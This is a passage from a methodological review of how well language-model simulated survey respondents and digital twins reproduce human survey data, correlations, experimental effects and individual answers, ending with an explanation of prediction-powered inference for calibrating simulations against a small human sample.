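The simulation exactly matches the share of people who answer "yes" to each question but reverses the relationship between the two answers. A scale that counts "yes" answers would average 1 in both samples, but its standard deviation would be 0.89 among people and 0.45 in the simulation.

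Few studies look for this kind of error. In their review, Hou and Wang count 23 reports that compare answers to single questions with human data, and only five that examine how answers to different questions fit together.

### Beliefs that hang together too tightly

Political scientists use the word constraint for how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts the same person's opinions on others. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared constraint in 28 language models and in the 2024 General Social Survey, using 52 attitude questions and demographic personas. They estimated polychoric correlations, which treat each ordered answer as a rough reading of a continuous opinion, and summarised them with two measures:

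- The first principal component is the single dimension that accounts for the most variance across all the questions. If every pair of the 52 questions had a correlation of 0.1, it would account for 12% of the variance. With correlations of 0.4, it would account for 41%.
- Effective dependence is based on the determinant of the correlation matrix, which is 1 when all the answers are unrelated and 0 when some answers predict another perfectly.

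Constraint was substantially higher in the simulated answers than in the human ones. A researcher who used the simulated answers would conclude that Americans' opinions follow a single divide more closely than they do.

Measures of overall constraint don't show whether the right opinions go together. In the two-question example, both samples have a first component that accounts for 80% of the variance and a determinant of 0.64, although the correlations have opposite signs. Barrie and Cerina therefore also compared the models' answers with the dimensions found in the human data. The models gave too much weight to the main dimension and lacked some of the weaker ones. A weaker dimension might, for example, separate people who are conservative about economics from those who are conservative about sexual morality.

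Much of the extra constraint comes from the persona. When Barrie and Cerina held the persona's traits constant, constraint fell far more among simulated respondents than among real ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* helps explain why. Across 15 survey questions, the persona accounted for 41% to 92% of the variance in answers from Gemini and GPT-5 mini, while the same traits accounted for 9% to 27% among people. If one combination of traits explains 65% of the variance in each of two answers, those traits alone produce a correlation of 0.65 between the answers. If it explains 18%, roughly the middle of the human range, they produce a correlation of 0.18.

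Most researchers ask each question in a separate prompt, which also removes some real relationships between answers because the model cannot see its earlier ones. Kumagae and Kaneko point out that this pairs answers at random among simulated respondents with the same persona. Real people with the same demographics differ in many ways that a persona leaves out, so their answers to different questions are still related.

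This may be why some relationships are too weak. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, against 20 human datasets. People's answers to a question about choosing between gambles had a correlation of about 0.28 with numeracy, but when GPT-5.6 Sol answered from demographic personas, the correlation was about 0.11. In a March 2026 US Census Bureau survey, people's answers to questions about the same subject were more closely correlated than their answers to questions about different subjects, by about 0.20 on average. For four of the models, this difference was between −0.09 and 0.07, so the questions barely formed separate scales.

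People are not perfectly consistent, and a good simulation should reproduce their inconsistencies. Chidichimo and colleagues found that people endorsed both a personality trait and its opposite about 8% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B did so 24% of the time, although in another personality dataset its percentages were the closest to the human ones. In a different task, people said how strongly they would believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed with it. About 48% of people lowered their belief at least once as agreement rose, but none of the simulated respondents did.

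### From opinions to life histories

*SSDataBench* extends the comparison from attitudes to other kinds of social data. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*, designed this benchmark to test whether simulated data reproduce five types of statistical pattern:

- the distribution of a single variable, such as years of schooling
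- the association between two variables, such as schooling and income
- the prediction of an outcome from several variables together
- the order of life events, such as leaving school, marrying and having a child
- the association between these sequences and people's characteristics.

Xie and colleagues tested 15 models against seven surveys. Four of the surveys follow the same people over time: the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (US), Add Health (US), the China Family Panel Studies, and Understanding Society (Britain). The others are the US Census, the Current Population Survey, and the General Social Survey.

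When the prompt gave little information about each person, the models tended to reduce a varied population to a few simple types. Hou and Wang cite pass rates close to zero on tests of life-event sequences. A pass rate doesn't show how large the mismatch is, and life histories are harder to simulate than answers to a typical opinion survey. But the result matters for research on how values change after marriage or unemployment, which needs realistic sequences as well as realistic opinions. Preliminary results suggest that training a model on data from the relevant field helps.

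### The respondent coverage gap

Correlations describe pairs of questions, so a simulation could in principle match all of them and still contain combinations of answers that no real person gives. Kumagae and Kaneko address this by comparing complete sets of answers. Their main measure is the ratio described earlier, on which a simulation scores 1 if it represents people as well as a second human sample would. They call it the respondent coverage gap:

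RCG = *d*₉₅(people → simulated) / *d*₉₅(people → other people).

Here *d*₉₅ is the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest match.

The distance between two respondents is their average difference across the questions both answered. Suppose they choose 3 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, vote for different parties, and give the same answer to a third question. The differences are 3/9, 1 and 0, so the distance is 0.44.

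The test in September 2026 used 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, and went as follows:

1. Choose a group of at least 100 people who share certain traits, such as women in their thirties. The number of shared traits ranged from none to eight.
2. Have the model answer as 100 people with those traits, and include up to three of the simulated respondent's earlier answers in each prompt.
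3. Compare these with 100 real members of the group, and repeat with 50 random draws of real people.
4. Average the results over all the groups, of which there were 730 for the World Values Survey and 603 for the American National Election Studies (ANES).

As a check, Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the simulated respondents with real people and got values of 1.00 for both surveys. The table shows the results for the models and three statistical baselines. "Adjusted" means the researchers first changed some of the simulated answers so that the percentages for every question matched the human ones.

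| Method | World Values Survey, 2017 | Adjusted | ANES, 2024 | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |
| Independent sampling | 1.158 | – | 1.250 | – |
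| Two-class model | 1.105 | – | 1.143 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | – | 1.091 | – |

Independent sampling draws each answer from the human percentages for that question, regardless of the respondent's other answers. The two-class model divides the group into two types of people, each with its own percentages for every answer. A Gaussian copula also reproduces how strongly each pair of questions is related. It converts people's ranked answers to points on a normal curve and estimates the correlations between them. It then draws new sets of values with those correlations and converts them back into answers that match the human percentages.

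Adjusting the percentages removed between 29% and 50% of each model's excess over 1. The adjusted models did better than independent sampling, which suggests that they capture something about which answers go together. They still did worse than the copula, which uses no information about what the questions mean.

The baselines had a considerable advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for scoring. In a further test on larger groups, they fitted the baselines to 100 other members of each group. On the World Values Survey, the copula's gap rose to 1.088 and that of independent sampling to 1.165, but the language models' gaps were still larger, at 1.186 to 1.264. On ANES, Llama did about as well as independent sampling, and every other model did worse.

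Even this version gives the baselines 100 people's answers to the questions, while the models had none. It shows that a researcher who already has such a sample can create more realistic extra respondents without a language model. It doesn't show that a copula could replace a language model for a new survey, because a copula needs people's answers before it can produce any.

Larger models narrowed the gap in three of four comparisons but never closed it. On a smaller set of groups, GPT-5.4 scored 1.199 on the World Values Survey and 1.262 on ANES (lower is better), compared with 1.270 and 1.390 for GPT-5.4 nano. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.238 and 1.250, compared with 1.218 and 1.356 for Flash-Lite. Both larger models were slightly better than independent sampling on ANES (1.266) but worse on the World Values Survey (1.161), and much worse than the copula on both (1.086 and 1.040). The larger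 models' respondents also clustered more tightly around typical sets of answers than the smaller models' respondents did.

Including all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers in the prompt reduced the gap for all six of the original models on both surveys. With this change, Gemma 4 beat independent sampling on the World Values Survey (1.113), and Llama beat it on ANES (1.156). Generating more respondents lowered the scores too, as it does for any method. With 10,000 per group instead of 100, three open-weight models still scored 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent sampling reached 1.00. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test models fine-tuned on survey data, and stronger models than the ones they tested exist in late 2026.

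Their results also show a weakness in one existing test of correlations. The test averages the answers within each demographic group, then checks whether the averages for different questions rise and fall together across groups. Independent sampling ignores all the connections between a person's answers, yet it scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the human sample. The test cannot detect the missing connections because shuffling answers among the members of a group leaves the group's averages unchanged. Researchers should therefore calculate correlations from individual respondents.

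### Do the questions measure the same thing?

Before comparing scale scores between groups or countries, researchers are expected to test for measurement invariance, which means that the questions measure the same thing in the same way in each group. The usual method is confirmatory factor analysis. It treats a person's answer *x* to a question as

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*,

where *η* is the person's position on the underlying value, *λ* (the loading) is how strongly the answer depends on it, *τ* (the intercept) is the expected answer when *η* is zero, and *ε* is everything else. There are three main levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

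- Configural invariance requires the same questions to belong to the same scales in both groups.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. Researchers can then compare relationships between scales.
- Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. Researchers can then compare average scores.

Suppose a survey asks how important it is to follow traditions, and the question has a loading of 0.8 in both samples but an intercept of 3.0 for people and 3.5 for simulated respondents. A simulated respondent who values tradition as much as a real person would score half a point higher. The gap wouldn't affect correlations, but comparing averages would show a difference in values that doesn't exist.

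Researchers fit the three versions in turn and check how much worse the fit becomes. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) used this test in a study of water and energy saving. It accepted each stricter version if the fit was good and three fit indices, including the comparative fit index (CFI, on which 1 is a perfect fit), each changed by no more than 0.01. *Position* (2025) argues that without such a test, researchers cannot treat a language model's score on a human questionnaire as equivalent to a person's.

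Human data often fail tests of measurement invariance too. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* analysed 374,565 people's answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire in the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2024. Only 17 of the 35 countries that took part more than once had metric invariance over time. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* used a looser standard that allows small differences. Two of four broad values met it in almost all rounds of the survey, but the other two met it only in some countries. A simulated sample should not have to pass a test that a second human sample would fail, so researchers should run the same comparison between human samples first.

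### Factor analyses of simulated answers

In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer questionnaires about basic needs and values as different personas. They concluded that the model had implicit theories of how different people would answer and applied them consistently enough. This held for an established scale and for a new one that the model could not have seen in training. But consistent theories can still be wrong about how strongly people's answers are related, which is what tests of metric invariance check.

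*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested invariance between simulated men and women. The CFI was 0.954 at the configural level and 0.953 at the metric level, but fell to 0.932 at the scalar level. The paper reports that its hypothesis was supported, with limited evidence for scalar invariance. Under the 0.01 rule, the scale would fail at the scalar level, so comparing the simulated men's and women's averages would be unsafe.

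Comparisons with human answers have found larger problems. According to Chidichimo and colleagues, Shen and Han studied simulated answers to depression and anxiety questionnaires and found that they were highly consistent within each scale but fitted the human factor structure poorly and failed the test of scalar invariance.

High consistency can be misleading because researchers normally treat it as a sign of quality. The standard measure, Cronbach's alpha, is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for *k* standardised questions with an average correlation of *r*. With five questions, alpha is 0.68 if the average correlation is 0.3 and 0.92 if it is 0.7. If the average correlation in human answers is 0.3, a simulation with an alpha of 0.92 matches human consistency less closely than one with an alpha of 0.68, even though its data look better.

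Simulated answers sometimes cover too few of the answer options to run the test. All nine models in the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* left out options that people had used in the European Social Survey. On one immigration question with a scale from 0 to 10, GPT-5.6 Sol used only 6 to 10. The researchers could not run the test because it needs answers for every option to estimate the boundaries between options. In a separate personality dataset, they could compare loadings for only five of the nine models. These differed from the human loadings by an average of 0.28 to 0.46, which is a large error for a quantity that usually lies between 0 and 1.

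*Plausible but Not Valid* reports similar problems with attitudes to work. It compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees, who had answered 68 questions in March and April 2020. One of its measures was Tucker's φ, which is 1 when two samples have the same pattern of loadings. But φ can also be high simply because all the loadings are positive. For 10 of the 37 models, φ on a work-engagement scale was no higher than shuffling the questions could produce.

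The best model scored 0.81 on an overall measure that combined six aspects of the data, compared with 0.82 for a Gaussian copula fitted to other employees and 0.89 for the real answers of the people being simulated. Four of seven indirect effects that were not significant among people were statistically significant in the simulated data. An indirect effect works through a third variable, for example when attitudes to change affect performance by affecting engagement. The human study had only 263 employees and could have missed some weak effects, so some of the four may be real.

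One proposed solution, from *Beyond Persona Prompting*, is to draw each simulated respondent's scores on five personality factors from a distribution with the same averages and correlations as human scores. A language model then answers the questions based on those scores. This guarantees realistic correlations between the factors but not between the answers, because the model may translate the scores into answers wrongly. The method also requires human data to estimate the factors.

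### Comparing countries

Researchers who study values often want to know how countries rank. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested country rankings with 42 questions and 30 countries from Round 11 of the European Social Survey. Two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered as 685 respondents from each country.

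When personas contained only basic demographics, the simulated and real country averages were essentially unrelated (median correlation across questions −0.03). Adding the country's name raised the median correlation to 0.52, compared with 0.98 between two random halves of the human sample. Further details about the respondent brought no consistent improvement. The simulated differences between countries therefore came mostly from what the models associated with each country's name.

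On some questions, the models ranked the countries backwards. Most of the prompts gave the answer scale only as numbers, such as "0–10". Adding words to explain what each end meant corrected the direction. A reversed question is an extreme failure of measurement invariance, because its loading has the wrong sign. Including it in a scale would cancel out some of the information from the other questions.

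Wang also compared the models with a simple baseline, the average of the real survey results from neighbouring countries. The baseline estimated each country's averages more accurately than the models did in any condition, and ranked the countries about as well. Larger models might do better, but a researcher who needs figures for a country missing from a survey should first try averaging the results from its neighbours.

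## Can simulated respondents reproduce experiments and individual people?

Simulated respondents often reproduce the direction of an experiment's result, but they usually exaggerate its size and often show effects where people show none. How well they predict one person's answers depends heavily on how relevant the model's information about that person is to the question. Interviews and earlier survey answers raised accuracy on common attitude questions by about 12 percentage points. In a broader test on newer topics, digital twins were hardly more accurate than demographic personas.

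### Direction, size and individuals

Suppose 60% of people support a policy, but support is only 55% among those who first read about its cost. A simulation in which support falls from 60% to 45% has the right direction, but its effect is three times as large as the real one.

A simulation can get the size of an effect right and still be wrong about individuals. If 60% of one group and 55% of the other express support, a program that assigns support at random in those proportions would reproduce the five-point effect but match individual people's answers only about half the time. A program that answered "support" for everyone would be right about more people but show no effect.

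### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence for simulated experiments comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*). The study covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated the answers of a representative sample of Americans in each experimental condition, and the difference in answers between conditions was the predicted effect.

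In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. But the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. The predictions could still be useful when averaged with human forecasts, since the combination was more accurate than either alone.

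Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested 15 megastudies, which compare many ways of changing the same attitude or behaviour. The correlations across their 606 effects were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason is that effects within a megastudy are similar in size. If the real effects have a standard deviation of 5 points and the predictions add random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation is 0.86. If the real effects have a standard deviation of only 2 points and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.55. A researcher choosing among ten similar messages should therefore expect a correlation closer to the megastudy figure than to 0.85.

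### Why a high correlation can go with the wrong sizes

A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It stays the same if every prediction is doubled or increased by ten points, as in this invented example:

| Message | Effect on people (points) | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 14 |
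| Correlation with people | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average error | – | 2.5 | 10 |

A researcher could correct simulation A by halving its predictions, but only after learning from human data that they are twice as large as they should be. The same correction works for other experiments only if the exaggeration is similar, and published estimates of it differ widely. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on their 1,052 participants and on Claude Opus 5.5 simulations of the same people. The median simulated effect was 8.2 times too large with demographic personas and 4.9 times too large with personas built from interviews and surveys. The correlation between simulated and real effects was 0.92 for the richer personas, but with only five experiments, its 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.99.

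Some of the exaggeration comes from simulated answers being too alike. Researchers usually report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD). If a treatment raises ratings by 0.24 points and people's ratings have an SD of 1.2, *d* is 0.2. A simulation with the same 0.24-point difference but an SD of 0.3 would give a *d* of 0.8. But with demographic personas, Opus 5.5's answers to General Social Survey questions had 70% of the human SD. If its answers in the experiments were similarly spread, this would inflate *d* by a factor of only 1.4, which is too little to explain all of the exaggeration, so the simulated differences must also have been too large.

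Even the smaller error that Bickley reports would lead a researcher to recruit only about a quarter of the people a study needs.

### Effects that people do not show

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, tested a wider range of research by repeating scenario experiments, where participants read a scenario and respond to it, from leading psychology and management journals. The paper's first version used GPT-4 on 154 experiments, with 618 main effects and 138 interactions. The revised version covers 156 experiments and adds Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. All three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

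| Result | GPT-4, first version | Three models, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects replicated | 76% | 73–81% |
| Interactions replicated | 47% | 46–63% |
| Significant results where people showed none | 72% | 68–83% |

A main effect is the overall difference a treatment makes. An interaction is a difference between effects, such as when a company's apology works better on loyal customers than on new ones. Interactions may be harder for models to predict, but the original estimates of them are also less certain. In an experiment with two treatments, estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many people.

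The first row should be read together with the last, because a replication rate means little without the rate of false positives. GPT-4 produced a significant result in the right direction for 76% of the main effects found in people, and a significant result for 72% of the findings that were null in people. A significant simulated result was therefore almost as likely when people showed no effect as when they did. If a researcher initially gave a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, a significant simulated result should raise that to only about 51%. This somewhat understates how informative GPT-4's results are, because the 72% includes significant results in either direction and some of the original studies may have missed real effects.

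False positives are common partly because researchers can simulate as many people as they like, and the simulated answers barely vary. Suppose a treatment has no effect on people, but the extra text in the prompt moves a model's average rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. With 500 simulated respondents per group and an SD of 0.3, the difference is 2.6 standard errors, which is statistically significant. With a human SD of 1.2, it would be 0.7 standard errors. Repeating the simulation would not expose the mistake, because the same text would move the ratings again.

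In one such case from Park's experiments, a treatment had almost no effect on people (*d* = 0.04, not significant). Simulations using demographic personas showed a significant positive effect of 0.23, and those using personas built from survey answers showed a significant negative effect of −0.16. Only the simulations that included interviews correctly showed no significant effect.

Published results are also an unreliable standard. In a large replication project, only about half of the social science findings held up when researchers retested them on people, with similar rates in fields from economics to education (Dolan, 2026, *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*). If half the findings in a set of papers are real and a model reproduces all of those, it would also have to reproduce 52% of the findings that are not real to reach a replication rate of 76%. The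 experiments that Cui's team chose may be more reliable than average, but a model that reproduces more published findings than human retests do is probably copying some of the literature's errors. A new, large human experiment would be a better standard.

### Matching the direction

A study can count a simulated effect as correct if it has the same sign as the human effect, or it can also require the two to agree on statistical significance. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use both rules in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*. Under the stricter rule, they classify each effect as positive, negative or not significant, and require the human and simulated classifications to match. Unlike a comparison of signs, this rule penalises false positives.

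One study tested GPT-4o on three foreign policy experiments first published in 2022. These examined whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses, whether they are more likely to see a military incident as deliberate when it causes deaths, and whether they think less of a proposal from an adversary. GPT-4o's classifications matched the human ones in all three experiments when participants decided alone. When participants decided in groups, either as equals or as advisers to a leader, the effects had the same sign in five of six comparisons.

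These results are encouraging but rest on few cases. Random guesses would get the sign right in at least five of six comparisons 11% of the time, and the six comparisons use the same three tasks. GPT-4o had also probably seen many descriptions of all three biases during training. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people, where the direction of an effect matters more than its size.

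*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested ten models with four kinds of prompt, from no persona to a detailed backstory, and found that their agreement with human experiments was limited and inconsistent. Neither larger models nor simple combinations of models were reliably better. Training on past experiments looks more promising. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). In studies left out of the training, their best model matched the distribution of people's answers 36% better. That measure does not show whether the predicted effects were the right size, or whether the model predicted no effect where the experiments found none.

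### Could the models have memorised the results?

A model could predict the results of a published experiment by recalling the paper. Ashokkumar and colleagues checked for this by separately analysing experiments that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. In the 2024 working paper, the correlation for these experiments was 0.90, slightly higher than the overall figure. GPT-4 cannot have memorised their results, so memory alone does not explain its success.

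If an unpublished experiment tests a famous idea, information about that idea in the model's training data may be enough to predict the result. Relying on that information is legitimate if the researcher wants to predict similar experiments, but it gives less reason to trust a simulation of something new. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), twins showed a strong default effect, a tendency to stay with the preselected option, in a classic experiment on organ donation, but not in a new experiment on the same effect.

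Another test is to change a few words in an existing question so that its meaning is very different. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, and human and simulated answers diverged noticeably, even for Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. A model that relies on a question's resemblance to a well-known one will still give the well-known answer when the new wording has changed how people respond.

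### How well can a model predict one person?

People don't always give the same answer twice, so a simulation can't be expected to match every answer. Park and colleagues therefore asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later. A simulation's normalised accuracy is its accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80 of 100 answers and the simulation matches 68 of the originals, the normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%.

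That 85% is also the best-known result from the 2024 version of Park's study, for simulations based on two-hour interviews. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this is not the share of answers that matched, and that demographic personas already reached about 70%. The 2026 revision of Park's study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw figures for 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The third column of the table divides them by the retest figure. The simplest baseline is always choosing the sample's most common answer, and the last column shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closes.

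| Method | Exact matches | Normalised accuracy | Progress from baseline to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Decision trees | 72.6% | 91% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Same people, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

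Giving everyone the same answer has a normalised accuracy of 75%, so 85% or 87% is less impressive than it sounds. Still, the interviews closed half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. Given both interviews and survey answers, Opus 5.5 matched decision trees trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, without needing any such answers. Demographic personas were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, as in the Taiwanese study.

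Interviews helped partly because they contained some of the answers. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview questions, but participants had still stated the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions. The transcripts gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. A much shorter interview might be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript.

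People's own consistency is a useful benchmark, but a model can exceed it. Suppose someone is undecided about a policy and says "favour" 80% of the time. Two of this person's answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts "favour" will be right 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118% (80/68). Memory can have the opposite effect. People who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than their opinions are, which raises the benchmark and lowers the model's normalised accuracy. Researchers should therefore report raw accuracy and retest consistency as well as normalised accuracy.

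### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues' results are much less favourable. They ran 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes between April and June 2025, on topics such as privacy, misinformation and hiring by algorithm. The 1,784 participants had previously answered more than 500 questions, including ones about their personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. For each participant, GPT-4.1 received all these answers and then took the new studies as that person's twin.

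For each outcome, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's answer, with distance measured as a share of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
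|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins and demographic personas did not differ significantly in accuracy. The twins were better at telling people apart, but their correlation of 0.197 with people's actual answers accounts for only about 4% of the variance between people. Inconsistent human answers cannot explain a figure this low, because even if people's answers had a retest correlation of just 0.5, correcting for it would raise the figure only to 0.28.

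These outcomes were hard to predict by any method. Decision trees trained on up to 650 participants' answers to the same question never reached a correlation of 0.29. The twins did as well as decision trees trained on about 180 people, which could help a company identify which customers are more likely to buy a new product. The twins were less useful for estimating averages. Their average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, about as accurate as averaging the answers of eight to ten real people.

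Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- Too little individuality. Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. They were also closer to those of a model with no information about the person (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own answers (0.252).
- Stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer still to those of the demographic personas (0.132).
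- Unequal accuracy. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological bias. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- Too much rationality. They tended to know the correct answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and they did not reproduce some common errors of judgement.

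The distances in the first two items exaggerate the problem somewhat. People's answers contain chance variation that no model can predict, so even an ideal prediction would differ from them, while two predictions from the same model can easily be close together. Retesting people would show how much of the 0.252 is unavoidable. Park and colleagues made a similar comparison using exact matches. Their simulations based on demographics matched a generic simulation 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers matched the generic simulation 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. People repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

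### How both results can hold

An 85% score and a correlation of 0.20 sound contradictory, but they measure different things. Peng and colleagues note that Park's 2024 study also reported much higher correlations because it calculated them across questions for each person, while theirs are across people for each question. Here two people rate three statements from 1 to 5, and a model gives both of them the average rating:

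| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Model's answer for both | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | – |

The model has learned which statements are popular, so its predictions correlate very highly with each person's answers. But its predictions do not distinguish Ann from Ben on any statement. Researchers who want to know who holds an opinion need the correlation across people.

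Detailed information raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points over demographics in Park's study and by almost nothing in Peng's. The choice of measure explains only part of this difference. The most likely other reason is that Park's interviews and surveys covered politics, religion and family life, as the General Social Survey does, whereas a personality test reveals little about someone's view of hiring algorithms. Park's results support this, because the added detail did not improve predictions in five economic games played for real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and survey answers and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using people's own choices from a retest gave 0.21.

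The information in the prompt probably matters more than the model. Opus 5.5 is stronger than GPT-4.1 and might have done better on the new studies, but Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and other settings, and the highest correlation was 0.232. The 2024 version of Park's study had already reached 85% with an older model.

### Tests for experiments and twins

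These findings suggest what a validation study should report for each target.

| Target | Main measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of an effect | Share of effects classified the same way: positive, negative or none | A second human experiment |
| Size of an effect | Slope and intercept when human effects are regressed on simulated ones | A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 |
| Null effects | Share that are significant in the simulation | About 5% |
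| One person's answers | Exact matches, and the correlation across people for each question | Most common answer, demographic persona and human retest |

In the invented example with four messages, simulation A's slope of 0.5 shows that it exaggerates effects, which the correlation does not show. Simulation B has a slope of 1 but an intercept of −10, so researchers need both numbers. To count false positives fairly, researchers should simulate no more respondents than the human experiment had. The human experiment also has to be large enough to show that an effect is close to zero, since a small study can miss a real effect.

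The precautions against contamination in opinion surveys apply here too. Some of the experiments should be new in design as well as unpublished, because digital twins behaved so differently in the classic and new tests of the default effect. Researchers should also preregister the analysis and compare each digital twin with a persona based only on demographics, using the same model and questions, to test whether the extra information about each person improves accuracy.

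## Can a small human sample correct the simulation?

A small human sample can correct the simulation, but only for the question those people answered, and adding the simulated answers to the human ones usually helps only a little. If a few hundred people answer the same question as the model, a researcher can measure the simulation's error, subtract it and report an interval with about the right coverage. In two published tests, on surveys and on moral dilemmas, the simulated answers added as much precision as recruiting 1% to 14% more people. A model that predicted individuals' answers better would add much more precision.

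### Resemblance and calibration

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify a result based on simulated answers. Heuristic validation, their term for the "validate-then-simulate" approach, relies on how well simulated and human answers matched on other questions. In statistical calibration, researchers collect both simulated and human answers to the question under study and use the differences to adjust the estimate.

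Replacing people entirely is safe only if the model has not seen the questions in training and its errors are unrelated to the other variables in the analysis. The paper takes these conditions from work by Jens Ludwig and colleagues. Errors that cancel out in the overall result can still distort the differences between groups.

Even rare errors can badly distort results. Hullman's team cite a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. A regression using these labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% intervals covered the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher can't rule out such errors without human answers.

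Calibration assumes that the human sample represents the target population, or that the researcher knows how to weight it so that it does. It also assumes that the model has not learned from those people's answers. The model doesn't have to be accurate, because a poor model adds little precision and the interval reflects this.

Heuristic evidence is good enough for exploratory work, such as finding confusing questions or choosing which of many designs to try on people, because researchers will later check the model's suggestions against human answers. Small effects are a problem even in exploratory work. In four simulated experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects. Claims about what people think, or how a treatment changes their answers, need calibration.

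### How prediction-powered inference works

The best-known calibration method is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. To estimate a percentage, a researcher would:

1. Draw a random sample of *n* people from the target population and ask them the question. This is the calibration sample.
2. Have the model answer as each of these people.
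3. Have the model answer as *N* other people from the same population, whose traits are known but whose answers are not.
4. Subtract each sampled person's real answer from the simulated one and average the differences. This average, called the rectifier, estimates the model's bias.
5. Subtract the rectifier from the average of the *N* simulated answers.

If *Y* is a person's answer and *f* is the model's answer for that person, the estimate is

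*θ* = (average of *f* over the *N* others) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* sampled people),

and its 95% interval is

*θ* ± 1.96 × √(Var(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*).

The first term under the square root is the uncertainty about the model's bias. It shrinks only as more people answer, so the number of people limits the precision no matter how many answers the model generates.

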